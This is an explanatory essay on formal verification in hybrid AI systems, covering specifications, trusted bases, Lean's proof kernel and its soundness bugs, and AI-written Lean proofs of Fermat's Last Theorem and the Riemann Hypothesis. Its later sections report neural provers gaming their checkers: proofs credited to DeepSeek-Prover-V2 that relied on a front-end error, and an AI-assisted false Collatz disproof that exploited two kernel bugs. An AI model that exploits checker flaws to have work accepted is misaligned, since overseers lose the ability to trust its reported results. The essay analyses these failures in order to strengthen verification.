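# Formal verification in hybrid AI systems: what it shows about their reasoning and what it can guarantee about neural components

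## Hybrid systems, specifications and what a formal guarantee says

A hybrid AI system, which many researchers call "neurosymbolic", combines neural and symbolic components that pass results to each other. A neural component, such as an image classifier or a language model, gets its behaviour from weights, which are numbers that a training procedure has adjusted to fit data. There are often billions of weights, and an engineer who reads them learns very little about what the component will do with its next input. A symbolic component, such as a route planner, a database engine or a program that checks mathematical proofs, applies explicit rules to symbols with a defined meaning, and an engineer can follow what it does step by step.

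Formal verification comes from hardware and software engineering. It means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a formal description of what it should do, in every case that the assumptions allow. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) lists Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the firms that use it. Such proofs work best on rules and symbols, so a hybrid system looks like a way to apply them to AI.

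Researchers disagree about which systems count as hybrid. In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, which covers work from 2020 to mid-2026, Mättas, Järv and Tammet count a system as hybrid only if symbols with well-defined semantics take a direct part in its learning or inference. This includes a chatbot that writes a database query for an engine to execute, but not one that only retrieves documents. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) use a much broader definition, which includes neural networks whose training penalises violations of physical laws. The narrower definition is more useful for questions about proof, because a proof must be about something with a defined meaning.

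### Four arrangements

Mättas and colleagues sort the ways of coupling the components into nine patterns. Four arrangements are enough to show how much depends on what each component passes to the others.

A perception network can supply the inputs to logic rules. DeepProbLog, a 2018 programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, has a standard exercise in which the system receives two pictures of handwritten digits and has to give their sum. The network assigns each picture a probability for every digit from 0 to 9, and the logic program does the adding. To find the probability that the sum is 3, the program multiplies the two probabilities for each pair that makes 3 (0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, 3 and 0) and adds the four products.

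A language model can translate an English question into formal constraints for a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all of them. If somebody asks whether five meetings fit into two rooms, given who has to attend which, the solver either finds a timetable or establishes that none exists. Chiatti and colleagues point out that a correct solver doesn't make the whole system reliable, because the language model still has to pick the right tool and use its output properly. They describe both steps as often brittle.

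In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a neural network proposes steps towards a proof in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. Lean's checker accepts the proof only if every step follows by the rules of Lean's logic.

Finally, a shield can constrain a learned policy. A policy is the component that picks a robot's or a program's next action, and here it is a neural network trained by trial and error. The shield is a symbolic component that blocks or replaces any proposed action that would violate a specification. If a warehouse robot's policy proposes driving into an aisle where somebody is standing, the shield substitutes a halt. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a workshop of the French research agency CNRS, sharply distinguishes shielding from penalising bad actions during training. Training can trade a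 penalty off against a larger reward elsewhere, whereas a shield checks each proposed action, though in this example it works only if the sensors have detected the person in the aisle.

Verification depends heavily on where the neural component sits in the system. Lean checks what AlphaProof's network proposes, so a bad proposal only wastes time. The adding program in DeepProbLog doesn't check the network's reading of the digits. If the network misreads an 8 as a 5, the program will correctly add 3 and 5 and still give the wrong sum for the pictures.

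### A car that stops for two symbols

A car might use a neural network to process camera images and report two symbols, "pedestrian" and "red light", each either true or false. A symbolic component would then apply one rule, "stop if either is true".

The requirement for this car is roughly that it should hit nobody and should not run red lights. That requirement concerns physical objects, which the rule cannot access directly. The rule takes in symbols and sends a command to the brakes. A specification is the requirement written in a formal language, so that a machine can test whether something satisfies it. Here it has to be written in terms of symbols and commands: whenever "pedestrian" or "red light" is true, the brake command is on.

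This way of separating the two comes from requirements engineering. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, locates requirements in the environment, the part of the world in which people will observe and judge a machine's effects. He restricts specifications to what machine and environment share, such as the position of a switch. Pamela Zave, who developed the framework with him, puts it more strongly: where requirements are concerned, the environment is the only thing. Jackson links them by an entailment,

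E, S ⊢ R

which means that from the facts about the environment E and the specification S one can deduce the requirement R, with no further knowledge of the environment.

His example is a lift that has to stop level with a floor. The control software can only switch the motor and read a sensor, so it cannot observe the car itself. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts up another 8 inches once the motor is off. The specification "switch the motor off when the sensor comes on" therefore leaves the car a quarter of an inch short of the floor, which is close enough. If the brake wears and the car coasts 12 inches, it stops nearly four inches too high. The software still meets its specification, but the statement in E about how far the car coasts is no longer true.

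### The form of a guarantee

Wing writes the basic claim of formal verification as M ⊨ P: the model M satisfies the property P. Where surroundings matter, she adds a description of the environment on the left. With S for the specification and A for all the assumptions, the general form is

A, M ⊨ S

or in words, model M satisfies specification S under assumptions A. "Model" here means a mathematical description of the system, which may or may not have a trained network in it. For a self-driving car, in Wing's example, M is the whole car with its vision component and the assumptions describe traffic, roads and pedestrians.

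The stopping rule is small enough to verify by checking every case. M is a function from two truth values to a brake command, and A is the condition that each symbol is either true or false, so there are four cases. In three of them, at least one symbol is true and the rule turns the brake command on, as S requires. In the fourth, neither symbol is true and any output satisfies S. M therefore satisfies S in all four cases.

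Testing every case amounts to a proof when there are only four, but it quickly becomes impractical as the number grows. A function of two 32-bit integers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, which would take a computer about 585 years to test at a billion per second. Testing can therefore cover only a sample of the inputs, and passed tests don't show what happens on the rest. A proof covers them all by reasoning about variables that stand for any input. If the claim is false, verification can instead produce a counterexample, an input or sequence of events that violates the specification, which is often more useful to an engineer.

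A verification method is sound if it never reports a proof of a false claim about the model, and complete if it finds a proof of every true one. Engineers often give up completeness to save computation. For example, suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and the task is to prove that x − x is below 0.5. A tool that tracks only ranges calculates that the result lies in the range from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1, so it can't prove the claim, even though x − x is always 0. The tool is sound, since the true value lies in its range, but it is incomplete, so its failure to find a proof is no evidence that the claim is false.

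### How a correct proof can mislead

Soundness concerns the step from A and M to S. Each of the three can be wrong while that step is perfectly right.

A famous case of a wrong M is binary search, which finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. Jon Bentley proved a version correct in his textbook *Programming Pearls* and tested it too. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reports that this version contained a bug that went unnoticed for two decades, and that he had put the same bug into Java's standard library. The program finds the middle of the list by adding two positions and dividing by two. The reasoning is correct for whole numbers of any size, but a Java integer cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, a little over two billion. A larger sum wraps round to a negative number, so the program looks for an entry at a position that doesn't exist. The fault can only appear in lists of about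 a billion entries or more. Bloch concludes that proving a program correct is not enough and that one has to test it as well.

S is flawed if it leaves out something people cared about. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Serious projects have milder versions of this problem. The microkernel seL4, the core of an operating system, is one of the best-known examples of verified software. *The Proof*, by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, opens with a warning that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean or what you want". In 2009 the group proved that the kernel's C code agreed with its specification, but this did not establish security properties such as confidentiality, meaning that nobody can read data without permission. The group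 later proved that the specification implies those properties.

The seL4 team publishes its assumptions, A, in *What the Proofs Assume*. The proofs assume that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct, and that roughly 1,200 lines of boot code have brought the kernel into a proper starting state. They also assume that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could leak, which the team knows is false because the model omits timing. The confidentiality result therefore holds only for the channels in the model.

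The trusted base is everything that must be right for a verified result to hold but that nobody has proved. It includes the logic, the proof checker, and assumptions about hardware and low-level code, which the team thinks are much more likely to cause trouble than the other two. The team reasonably doesn't find this list embarrassing, because it cuts what a user must trust from many thousands of lines of code to a few specific pieces.

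Assumptions about people can fail, just as assumptions about hardware can. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, imagines a door that opens for a valid password. A flawless program for this door would keep strangers out of an office, but not out of a care home where the residents share passwords because they cannot remember their own.

AI makes all of this harder, especially A. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) contrasts ordinary software, whose correctness is relative to a fixed and known model of the machine, with robots and similar systems, whose designers know the environment only in part. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists environment modelling, formal specification and system modelling, which correspond to A, S and M, among its five main challenges. Nobody can define "pedestrian" as a condition on pixels, so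 for perception there may be no S to write. *VERIFAI* (2019), which introduces a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, calls a formal specification for a perception component extremely difficult, if not impossible, and uses a specification for the whole system instead.

Wing also worries about circularity. A guarantee for a trained network has to include assumptions about the data it will receive in use. These may well be the same assumptions that went into building the network. If so, an error in them would undermine both the network and its verification. She suggests checking the assumptions separately, with statistical tools.

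### Four questions to ask of the car

For the car, all this comes down to four questions.

1. Does the specification match the requirement? The rule covers pedestrians and red lights and leaves out cyclists, dogs and fallen trees. It also makes the car stop dead in the middle of a junction if the light changes behind the line.
2. Do the symbols match the world? "Pedestrian" ought to be true exactly when there is a pedestrian ahead. This relation between a symbol and the thing it is meant to stand for is its grounding, and a network that misses a man in a dark coat at night breaks it.
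3. Does the conclusion follow? Given the values of the two symbols and the rule, is "stop" what the logic yields? The four cases above settle this.
4. Does the running system match the model? In the model a symbol is true or false. In the car the network puts out a score such as 0.7, some line of code compares it with a threshold, and by the time the brakes respond the image is a fraction of a second old.

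Verification settles whether the conclusion follows, and it can help show that the model matches the running system, as it did when the seL4 team carried its proof down to the binary code. But the specification's fit to the requirement depends on what people want, and the symbols' fit to the world depends on facts such as the state of a street, so at least part of the evidence for each has to come from outside the proof.

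Easterbrook has a similar checklist for ordinary software. He asks whether the program satisfies its specification, whether the specification, given the facts about the domain, satisfies the requirements, and whether the developers found all the relevant requirements and facts. The checklist has no separate item for grounding, and Jackson suggests a reason. He says one may be unsure whether one car hit another in a traffic incident, but never whether somebody hit a particular key on a keyboard, because engineers designed the circuitry to remove the doubt. That is why he thinks it reasonable to demand formal specifications. A camera network produces a learned guess where classical verification could rely on a clean signal, so a car with a flawless rule can still hit somebody if the guess is wrong.

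### Why people hope for interpretability

Besides guarantees, people hope that hybrid systems will be interpretable, meaning that a person can inspect how an output came about. For example, if a self-driving car stops, an engineer can look up that "pedestrian" was true and "red light" false, and that the rule for stopping applied. Marra and colleagues say such systems are typically "interpretable by design" if the symbolic reasoning stays within bounded complexity and the neural and symbolic components attach the same meanings to the symbols. A person can then trace which symbols led to a prediction and correct mistakes. The second condition can fail unnoticed. They describe a car that has learned to represent pedestrians as red lights but still stops whenever it should.

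Chiatti and colleagues group the field's goals under four headings: Reasoning, Assurances, Interfacing and Learning (RAIL). They expect sound symbolic reasoning inside learning systems to allow verifiable constraints on those systems' outputs. They concede that their treatment is only qualitative so far and that the headings still need formal definitions and metrics. They call assurances the most challenging of the four for industrial systems.

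Both papers make narrower claims about interpretability than their general statements might suggest. Marra and colleagues say that a trace through the rules is faithful to the symbolic computation but doesn't by itself explain how the neural component arrived at its symbols. Chiatti and colleagues find the same gap in AlphaProof. A user can give it a new lemma (an intermediate result for use in a proof), and anyone can check the finished proof, but the system cannot explain why it proposed one lemma rather than another. Similarly, the car's log records that "pedestrian" was true when the car braked, but not whether the network was responding to a person or to the shadow of a lamp post.

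## What a proof checker certifies

A system that proves theorems in Lean avoids most of the difficulties that arise with the car. It has no camera images to interpret, and once its neural component has written a proof, the remaining work is symbolic. If a formal guarantee about a neural network's output is possible anywhere, it should be possible here.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. This is a complete theorem with its proof:

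```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line is the statement, which assumes two propositions, p and q, and a proof h that both are true (∧ means "and"). The conclusion, after the last colon, is that q and p are both true. The second line is the proof. The expression h.right extracts the proof of q from h, h.left extracts the proof of p, and And.intro joins the two into a proof of "q and p".

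An expression like the second line is a proof term. Every expression in Lean has a type, which says what kind of thing it is. The number 3 has the type "natural number", and a proof of q has the type q. To check a proof, Lean works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement. Here h has type p ∧ q, so h.right has type q, h.left has type p, and the whole term has type q ∧ p, as the statement requires. If h.left came first, the term would have type p ∧ q and Lean would reject it. A human reader would probably accept it, since the order doesn't affect whether the statement is true.

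Lean's kernel does this checking. In *What is the kernel?*, ammkrn describes it as a program with the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them. Most users never write proof terms by hand. They write tactics, commands that search for a term, and a large program called the elaborator turns the whole file into explicit terms for the kernel. In a discussion on the Lean community's chat (Carneiro, Wieser and others, 2024), Mario Carneiro calls the kernel a kind of backup plan. The elaborator is much bigger and more likely to have bugs, but nobody has to trust it to believe the result.

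The kernel checks a neural prover's proof term without any information about where it came from. A language model may have reached the term by insight, imitation or luck. If 999 of its 1,000 attempts are wrong, a sound kernel rejects those 999, and the one it accepts is as valid as a careful mathematician's proof. A bad proposal from AlphaProof's network therefore only wastes time.

All this depends on the kernel being sound. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large mathematical collaboration that used Lean, defines a soundness bug as a kernel bug that lets somebody prove a false statement. A single soundness bug can make every statement provable, because anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a proof establishes both A and not-A. From A it follows that "A or B" is true, whatever B is. Since not-A is also established, B follows, whether B is Fermat's Last Theorem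 or its negation.

### What the result rests on

A Lean proof has a trusted base, as the seL4 proofs do. It includes the axioms, which are propositions that the kernel accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. The first makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. The second, the axiom of choice, lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection. The third lets a proof treat related objects as equal, just as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction. A Lean command lists the axioms that a theorem depends on. If the proof is unfinished, the list also shows "sorry", the placeholder for a missing step, as an extra axiom.

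Nobody can fully prove that the logic itself is free of contradiction. Gödel showed that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, and *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that this applies to Lean. For some theorems, though, a proof guarantees truth as long as the logic is consistent. One example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that certain equations have no solutions in positive whole numbers. If a proved theorem of this kind were false, some particular numbers would solve one of the equations, and plain arithmetic would confirm it. Lean's logic would then prove both the theorem and its negation, so it would be inconsistent.

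The best evidence that Lean's logic is consistent is Carneiro's proof that it is consistent if standard set theory, with some added axioms about very large infinite sets, is consistent. In *Lean4Lean*, he notes that this earlier proof no longer applies directly because Lean 4, the current version, has new features. A talk abstract, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), confirms that nobody has yet written the soundness proof in a form that a machine can check.

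The kernel's code is a more practical concern, because a program that skips a check can accept an invalid proof even if the logic it implements is consistent. The official kernel is written in C++ and depends on other software, including a library for arithmetic on very large numbers.

Then there is the statement. The kernel confirms that a term proves what is written in the file, and somebody still has to make sure that the statement, including every definition it uses, is the one that people wanted. (Errors in translating ordinary language into Lean are a large subject of their own.)

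A user can also enlarge the trusted base without noticing. Lean has an option called native evaluation, which lets a proof run compiled code and accept the result unchecked when the kernel's own calculation would be too slow. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) warns that this adds the entire compiler to what one must trust. The security company Trail of Bits, with help from GPT-5.6, found an example, described in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). For one extreme kind of input, the compiled code of a text-handling function gave a different answer from the function's logical definition. This contradiction made it possible to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault, and the proof's list of axioms included an extra one that showed it had used native evaluation.

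### The comparator and the independent checkers

Reading the list of axioms inside the same file is not a safe test if the file's author may be dishonest. A Lean file can contain metaprograms, which run while Lean processes the file, and a malicious one can interfere with the check. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a release note from the organisation that develops Lean, describes a kernel bug of July 2026 that only such a program could exploit, and adds that malicious metaprograms already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

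The organisation recommends a tool called comparator for checking proofs from untrusted sources. The user writes the theorem they want proved in a reference file. Comparator confirms that the prover proved exactly that statement and used only permitted axioms, and it replays the proof through a fresh kernel. The July bug didn't affect comparator. Comparator also bans native evaluation, so it would have rejected the short "proof" of Fermat.

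Comparator still relies on a kernel, so it is useful to add a second kernel by a different programmer. A false proof then has to exploit a fault in each kernel to pass. The main alternative is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. *Checker "nanoda"* is part of Lean Kernel Arena, a site that runs the various kernels on shared tests. Carneiro wrote another kernel, Lean4Lean, in Lean itself. Lean4Lean can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and takes between 20% and 50% longer than the official kernel.

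### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after a reviewer found a serious gap in his earlier version. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a project to write a proof in Lean, which is one of the most ambitious uses of a proof checker so far. The current phase is funded until 2029 and for now assumes several deep results from before 1990 without proving them in Lean.

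In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its language model Claude had written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Dozens of copies of Claude worked in parallel on a shared platform. The proof has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, which stated the goal.

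The platform marked the theorem as proved on the evening of 17 August, but it had checked each piece separately, assuming the statements of the pieces it depended on. This could miss circular reasoning. If the proof of A uses B and the proof of B uses A, both pass, although neither has been proved. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, then built them as a single project. That build fails unless the final theorem rests on exactly the three standard axioms. They then ran comparator and a version of nanoda slightly modified to run faster, and both accepted the proof.

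Claude made many mistakes during the run. About an hour and a half before the end, one agent found that it had approved a false lemma because it had cancelled a term on the wrong side of an equation. Another false lemma passed one review that morning before a second agent found a counterexample. If the agents had not caught these errors, they would have spent hours trying to prove false statements, and a sound kernel would have rejected every attempt. In this respect the run went as the theory of untrusted provers predicts.

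It also shows that a reader has to take little about the content on trust. Many of the intermediate theorems carry famous names but are restricted versions, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general results. This doesn't weaken the conclusion, because the final statement uses only elementary arithmetic and the build derives Mathlib's own version of Fermat's Last Theorem from it. A reader who trusts the checkers can read that one line and the definitions it uses, and skip the other 13 million lines.

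### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Three weeks before that run finished, the same kind of evidence had supported a false claim. The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it's even and triple it and add one when it's odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted the conjecture.

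On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no placeholders, and both the official kernel and nanoda accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a kernel bug and reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the bug could also get past comparator.

skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length from a postmortem by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. The bug concerned data types that contain themselves inside another structure, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel handles these by generating an auxiliary definition, which in certain cases omitted part of the original definition before the kernel had checked that part. De Moura classes this as an error in the program, not in Lean's logic.

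Nanoda did check that part, but it had a different bug, and the false proof was built so that nanoda wrongly accepted the piece that the official kernel never inspected. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before the Lean report, but the proof had passed an earlier version. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the public report of the nanoda bug.

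De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works if users keep both kernels up to date, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs. This is correct, but it is worrying that an AI-assisted proof exploited both bugs, because someone is very unlikely to hit two unrelated bugs by accident.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the episode, notes that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle, which is older.

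### A verified program with two flaws

When the theorem is about a program, there is a further gap between the proof and the software people use. In his March 2026 lecture *Lean*, de Moura (2026) described how a general-purpose AI had converted zlib, a widely used C library for compressing files, into Lean and then proved the new version correct. His slide about the result, lean-zip, read "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input."

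In April Gopinathan reported two flaws in it. One allowed a denial of service, meaning that a hostile input could stop the program from working. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs to run. The first flaw was in behaviour that no specification covered and the second was in the trusted base, so neither contradicted anything the AI had proved.

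The first kind of flaw can arise in a compression library. A natural theorem to prove is that compressing any file and then decompressing it returns the original. This theorem covers the decompressor only when its input came from the compressor. If someone sends the decompressor a malformed file that no compressor produced, the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about what happens.

Some later claims are more careful. *ProofStudio* (2026) cites work in which Anthropic and Theorem used Claude to prove that no crashes occur at 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries. Rocq, another proof assistant, checked the proofs. The guarantee depends on explicit assumptions about execution and limits on the inputs.

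### When the prover searches for flaws

Defenders of Lean can fairly reply that soundness bugs are few, found in the open, and fixed fast. De Moura's team had a fix for the Collatz bug one hour after the report. The memory error behind Trail of Bits' short "proof" was fixed within about three hours, and the remaining mismatch within five days. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) adds that the three latest soundness flaws all require deliberately constructed input. A mathematician writing her own proofs would practically never trigger one by accident.

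For honest users this seems to me convincing enough to settle the matter.

 It is less convincing for a neural prover, which may produce millions of attempts under training that rewards acceptance.

Soundness bugs in Lean no longer look so rare. Carneiro reports that nobody ever reported one in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), of 10 August, lists five soundness bugs and one possible one, and two of the five could get past comparator. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) fixed three more on 21 August. That makes eight in about a month, counting the two point releases in July. Part of the reason is new code, since Carneiro says some soundness bugs entered Lean 4's kernel with features added for speed. People have also started to look much harder, with better tools. Patrick Hulin found one of the July bugs with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daniel Selsam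 of OpenAI reported the three August flaws using the company's internal models. An OpenAI agent then turned one of those three into two different exploits.

A quick repair also depends on somebody reporting the bug, and a prover in training may exploit one long before anybody notices. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* gives an example from before 2026. An error in Lean's front end, the software between the user and the kernel, let a tactic report success even though the kernel had not accepted a finished proof. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a neural prover, relied on this error. According to the paper, provers trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, can be expected to exploit any loophole that increases their reward.

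Independent checkers protect less well against a search for flaws than against accidental errors. If two checkers each wrongly accepted one false proof in a thousand, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only one in a million. But a prover that gets many tries and a reward for success will tend to find that one, as the Collatz proof illustrates. According to the postmortem, the Lean and nanoda bugs in that episode were unrelated, though *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a fierce critique of automated proving, blames blind spots that the two checkers shared. A better example of a shared blind spot came in August, when nanoda accepted the same bogus proof as the official kernel. Lean4Lean probably didn't have that flaw, but it did have the Collatz one, because Carneiro had carried over that part of the official design.

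A checker with its own correctness proof would give stronger assurance. Rocq has one, from the MetaRocq project. For Lean, Carneiro has so far verified parts of Lean4Lean, and this work has exposed one soundness bug in the official kernel. The largest gap he names in the theory is its treatment of inductive types, the family of data types involved in the Collatz bug, so the proof does not yet cover bugs of that kind.

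Even a finished correctness proof depends on its own specification and trusted base. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that built verified checkers for the output of untrusted solvers. Four of six independent reviews found faults in the formal definition of what the solvers' questions mean, although the agents' own tests had passed every time. One reviewer constructed a bogus question that the system both validated and certified, because two parts of the system interpreted the same symbol differently.

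Lean still has the advantage that a proof is a permanent file, which anyone can check again after a flaw in the checker is fixed. This matters for the Fermat proof because Anthropic's account mentions a move to Lean 4.33, and version 4.33.1, which fixed the flaw that nanoda shared, came out four days after the run ended. There is no particular reason to suspect that the proof exploits the flaw, and Wiles's proof supports the theorem in any case. Rechecking would matter more for a new theorem without a human proof. It also needs fairly little computing time, since a clean build of the Fermat project takes just under six hours on a 96-core machine. Lean FRO plans to make rechecking routine by February 2027 by including comparator in Lean and providing a single command that runs a proof through every kernel supplied with Lean.

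## Whether a checked output shows how the system reasoned

When Lean accepts a proof that a language model wrote, anyone who trusts the checker can believe the theorem. Many people hope that the checked output also shows how the system reasoned. Whether it does is hard to judge, partly because people use "interpretable" for three different properties.

An output is readable if a person can follow it, explanatory if it shows why the conclusion holds, and faithful if it describes the process that led the system to its answer. Suppose a system is asked whether 8,633 is prime and replies "No, 8,633 = 89 × 97". This reply is readable and explanatory, but it doesn't show how the system found the factors. The system may have tried one divisor after another, reproduced the answer from its training data, or used the fact that 8,633 is 93² − 4², which equals (93 − 4) × (93 + 4). Conversely, a log of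 every multiplication inside a neural network would be faithful, but nobody could read it.

### The argument and its premises

To get from a checked output to interpretable reasoning, one needs four premises:

1. The symbolic output fixes the answer, so the system can't produce this output and then answer something else.
2. A competent person can follow the output.
3. The symbols in it mean what that person thinks they mean.
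4. The output reflects how the system chose it.

If all four are true, someone who reads the output learns how the system reached its answer.

An online shop might handle returns with a hybrid system. A language model turns each case into formal rules and facts, and a solver derives either "refund" or "no refund". The shop accepts returns within 30 days. A customer ordered a kettle on 1 March, received it on 5 March and sent it back on 2 April. The model writes a rule that counts the 30 days from the order date. Under that rule, the customer returned the kettle after 32 days, so the solver correctly derives "no refund".

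A checker can confirm that this derivation is valid. The first premise holds as well, because the shop's engineers have built the software so that it pays out only when the solver derives "refund". Validity doesn't establish any of the other three. A derivation can be valid and much too long for anyone to follow. It also stays valid if somebody replaces "order date" with "x17" throughout, so the checker's verdict can't depend on what a reader takes the words to mean. (This problem gets much worse when a network has learned its symbols from data.)

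The derivation's validity can't establish the fourth premise either, because this checker, like Lean's kernel, has no information about how the derivation was produced. One model might have read the policy carefully and arrived at the derivation, while another might have reached the same derivation by deciding to refuse and then looking for a reading of the policy that allowed refusal.

### The Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines

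A recent proof gives an unusually good test of whether people can follow a checked output. The Riemann Hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at the negative even integers. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The zeta function also equals a product with one factor for each prime number, which is why its zeros give information about how the primes are distributed.

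On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He posted a four-page note and a Lean library, but no paper. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Maier (2026) reports that the library has 175,187 files, about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments.

The Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement the next day, which appears in full in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), a Chinese news report. They declared "full confidence" in the proof and certified four things:

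- The statement is correct. It comes from Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. It was there well before the proof, as Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe a formal statement of the hypothesis as part of their work on the library.
- The library compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same export file, which contains the bare proof without the source code.
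- The library proves that statement and not a lookalike. Two separate tools, one of them comparator, confirmed this.
- The proof is valid. Lean's official kernel accepted it, as did several independent checkers.

Two of those checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory is consistent. Lean4Lean also accepted the library. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), nanoda took about 28 minutes and con-leche just over three. A few runs were slower, and Maier notes that on the morning of 22 November the official kernel had accepted every module separately but hadn't finished with the complete export. Even so, Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran many of the checks, put the chance that "anything is fishy here" at "approximately zero".

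Mathematicians could be very sure of the theorem within two days, but they couldn't follow the proof, and neither could its author. Mint (2026) reports that Alpöge wrote that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He had chosen the approach, and Claude had supplied key steps. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, he warned in a footnote that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Kevin Buzzard, who helped to verify the result, calls the situation ridiculous and unprecedented because mathematicians know that the proof is correct but don't know what it is.

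The proof's length gives a poor idea of how difficult it is. Alpöge wrote in his note that the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, and many news reports repeated this as fact. He later said the number was a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He also admitted that the code was full of unnecessary material. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions made with Claude. The compact one has about 76,000 lines and the one meant for readers has about 300,000, not counting comments and blank lines. Lean was very useful for shortening the proof because it could confirm after each cut that the proof still worked.

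### What people have understood since

Some of the mathematics is becoming clear. Maier traces the argument to Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used to prove a similar hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. The method relies on polynomials that vanish many times over at each point to be counted. A polynomial of degree 10 has at most 10 zeros, and a zero of multiplicity 5 counts as five of them, so there can be at most two such points. Multiplicity has no obvious meaning for whole numbers. According to Alpöge's note, Claude had the decisive idea of imitating it with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another.

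Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published an account explaining the core argument in 15 steps. A central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large. Number theorists often use this kind of tension. For example, a whole number divisible by 1,000 and between −1,000 and 1,000 has to be 0.

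The 22 November version of Rubinstein's account was 265 pages long, and he had not yet proved several intermediate results in a form that people could readily understand. Two other expositions are much longer: one from the rh-lean-roadmap project has 1,687 pages, and one by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki has 1,155. AI did a significant part of the work on both, and Root.cz reports that nobody had yet completed a full independent human review. Rubinstein also used AI, namely Claude, Codex and Gemini. For Anthropic's shorter versions, Claude wrote both the explanations and the code, according to HeadTopics' *Riemann hypothesis*.

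These explanations may well be good mathematics, but people and models wrote them after the proof existed, so they can make the proof readable without showing how Claude found it.

No one knows how short the proof will become. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expects under 10,000 pages and perhaps under 1,000, according to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. In October OpenAI published an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the problem. A few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed that proof to half a page, as Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports. But Jonathan Keating of Oxford thinks that the earlier proof mostly combined ideas people had already considered, and that the Riemann proof seems to use completely different ones. If he is right,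 it may be much harder to condense.

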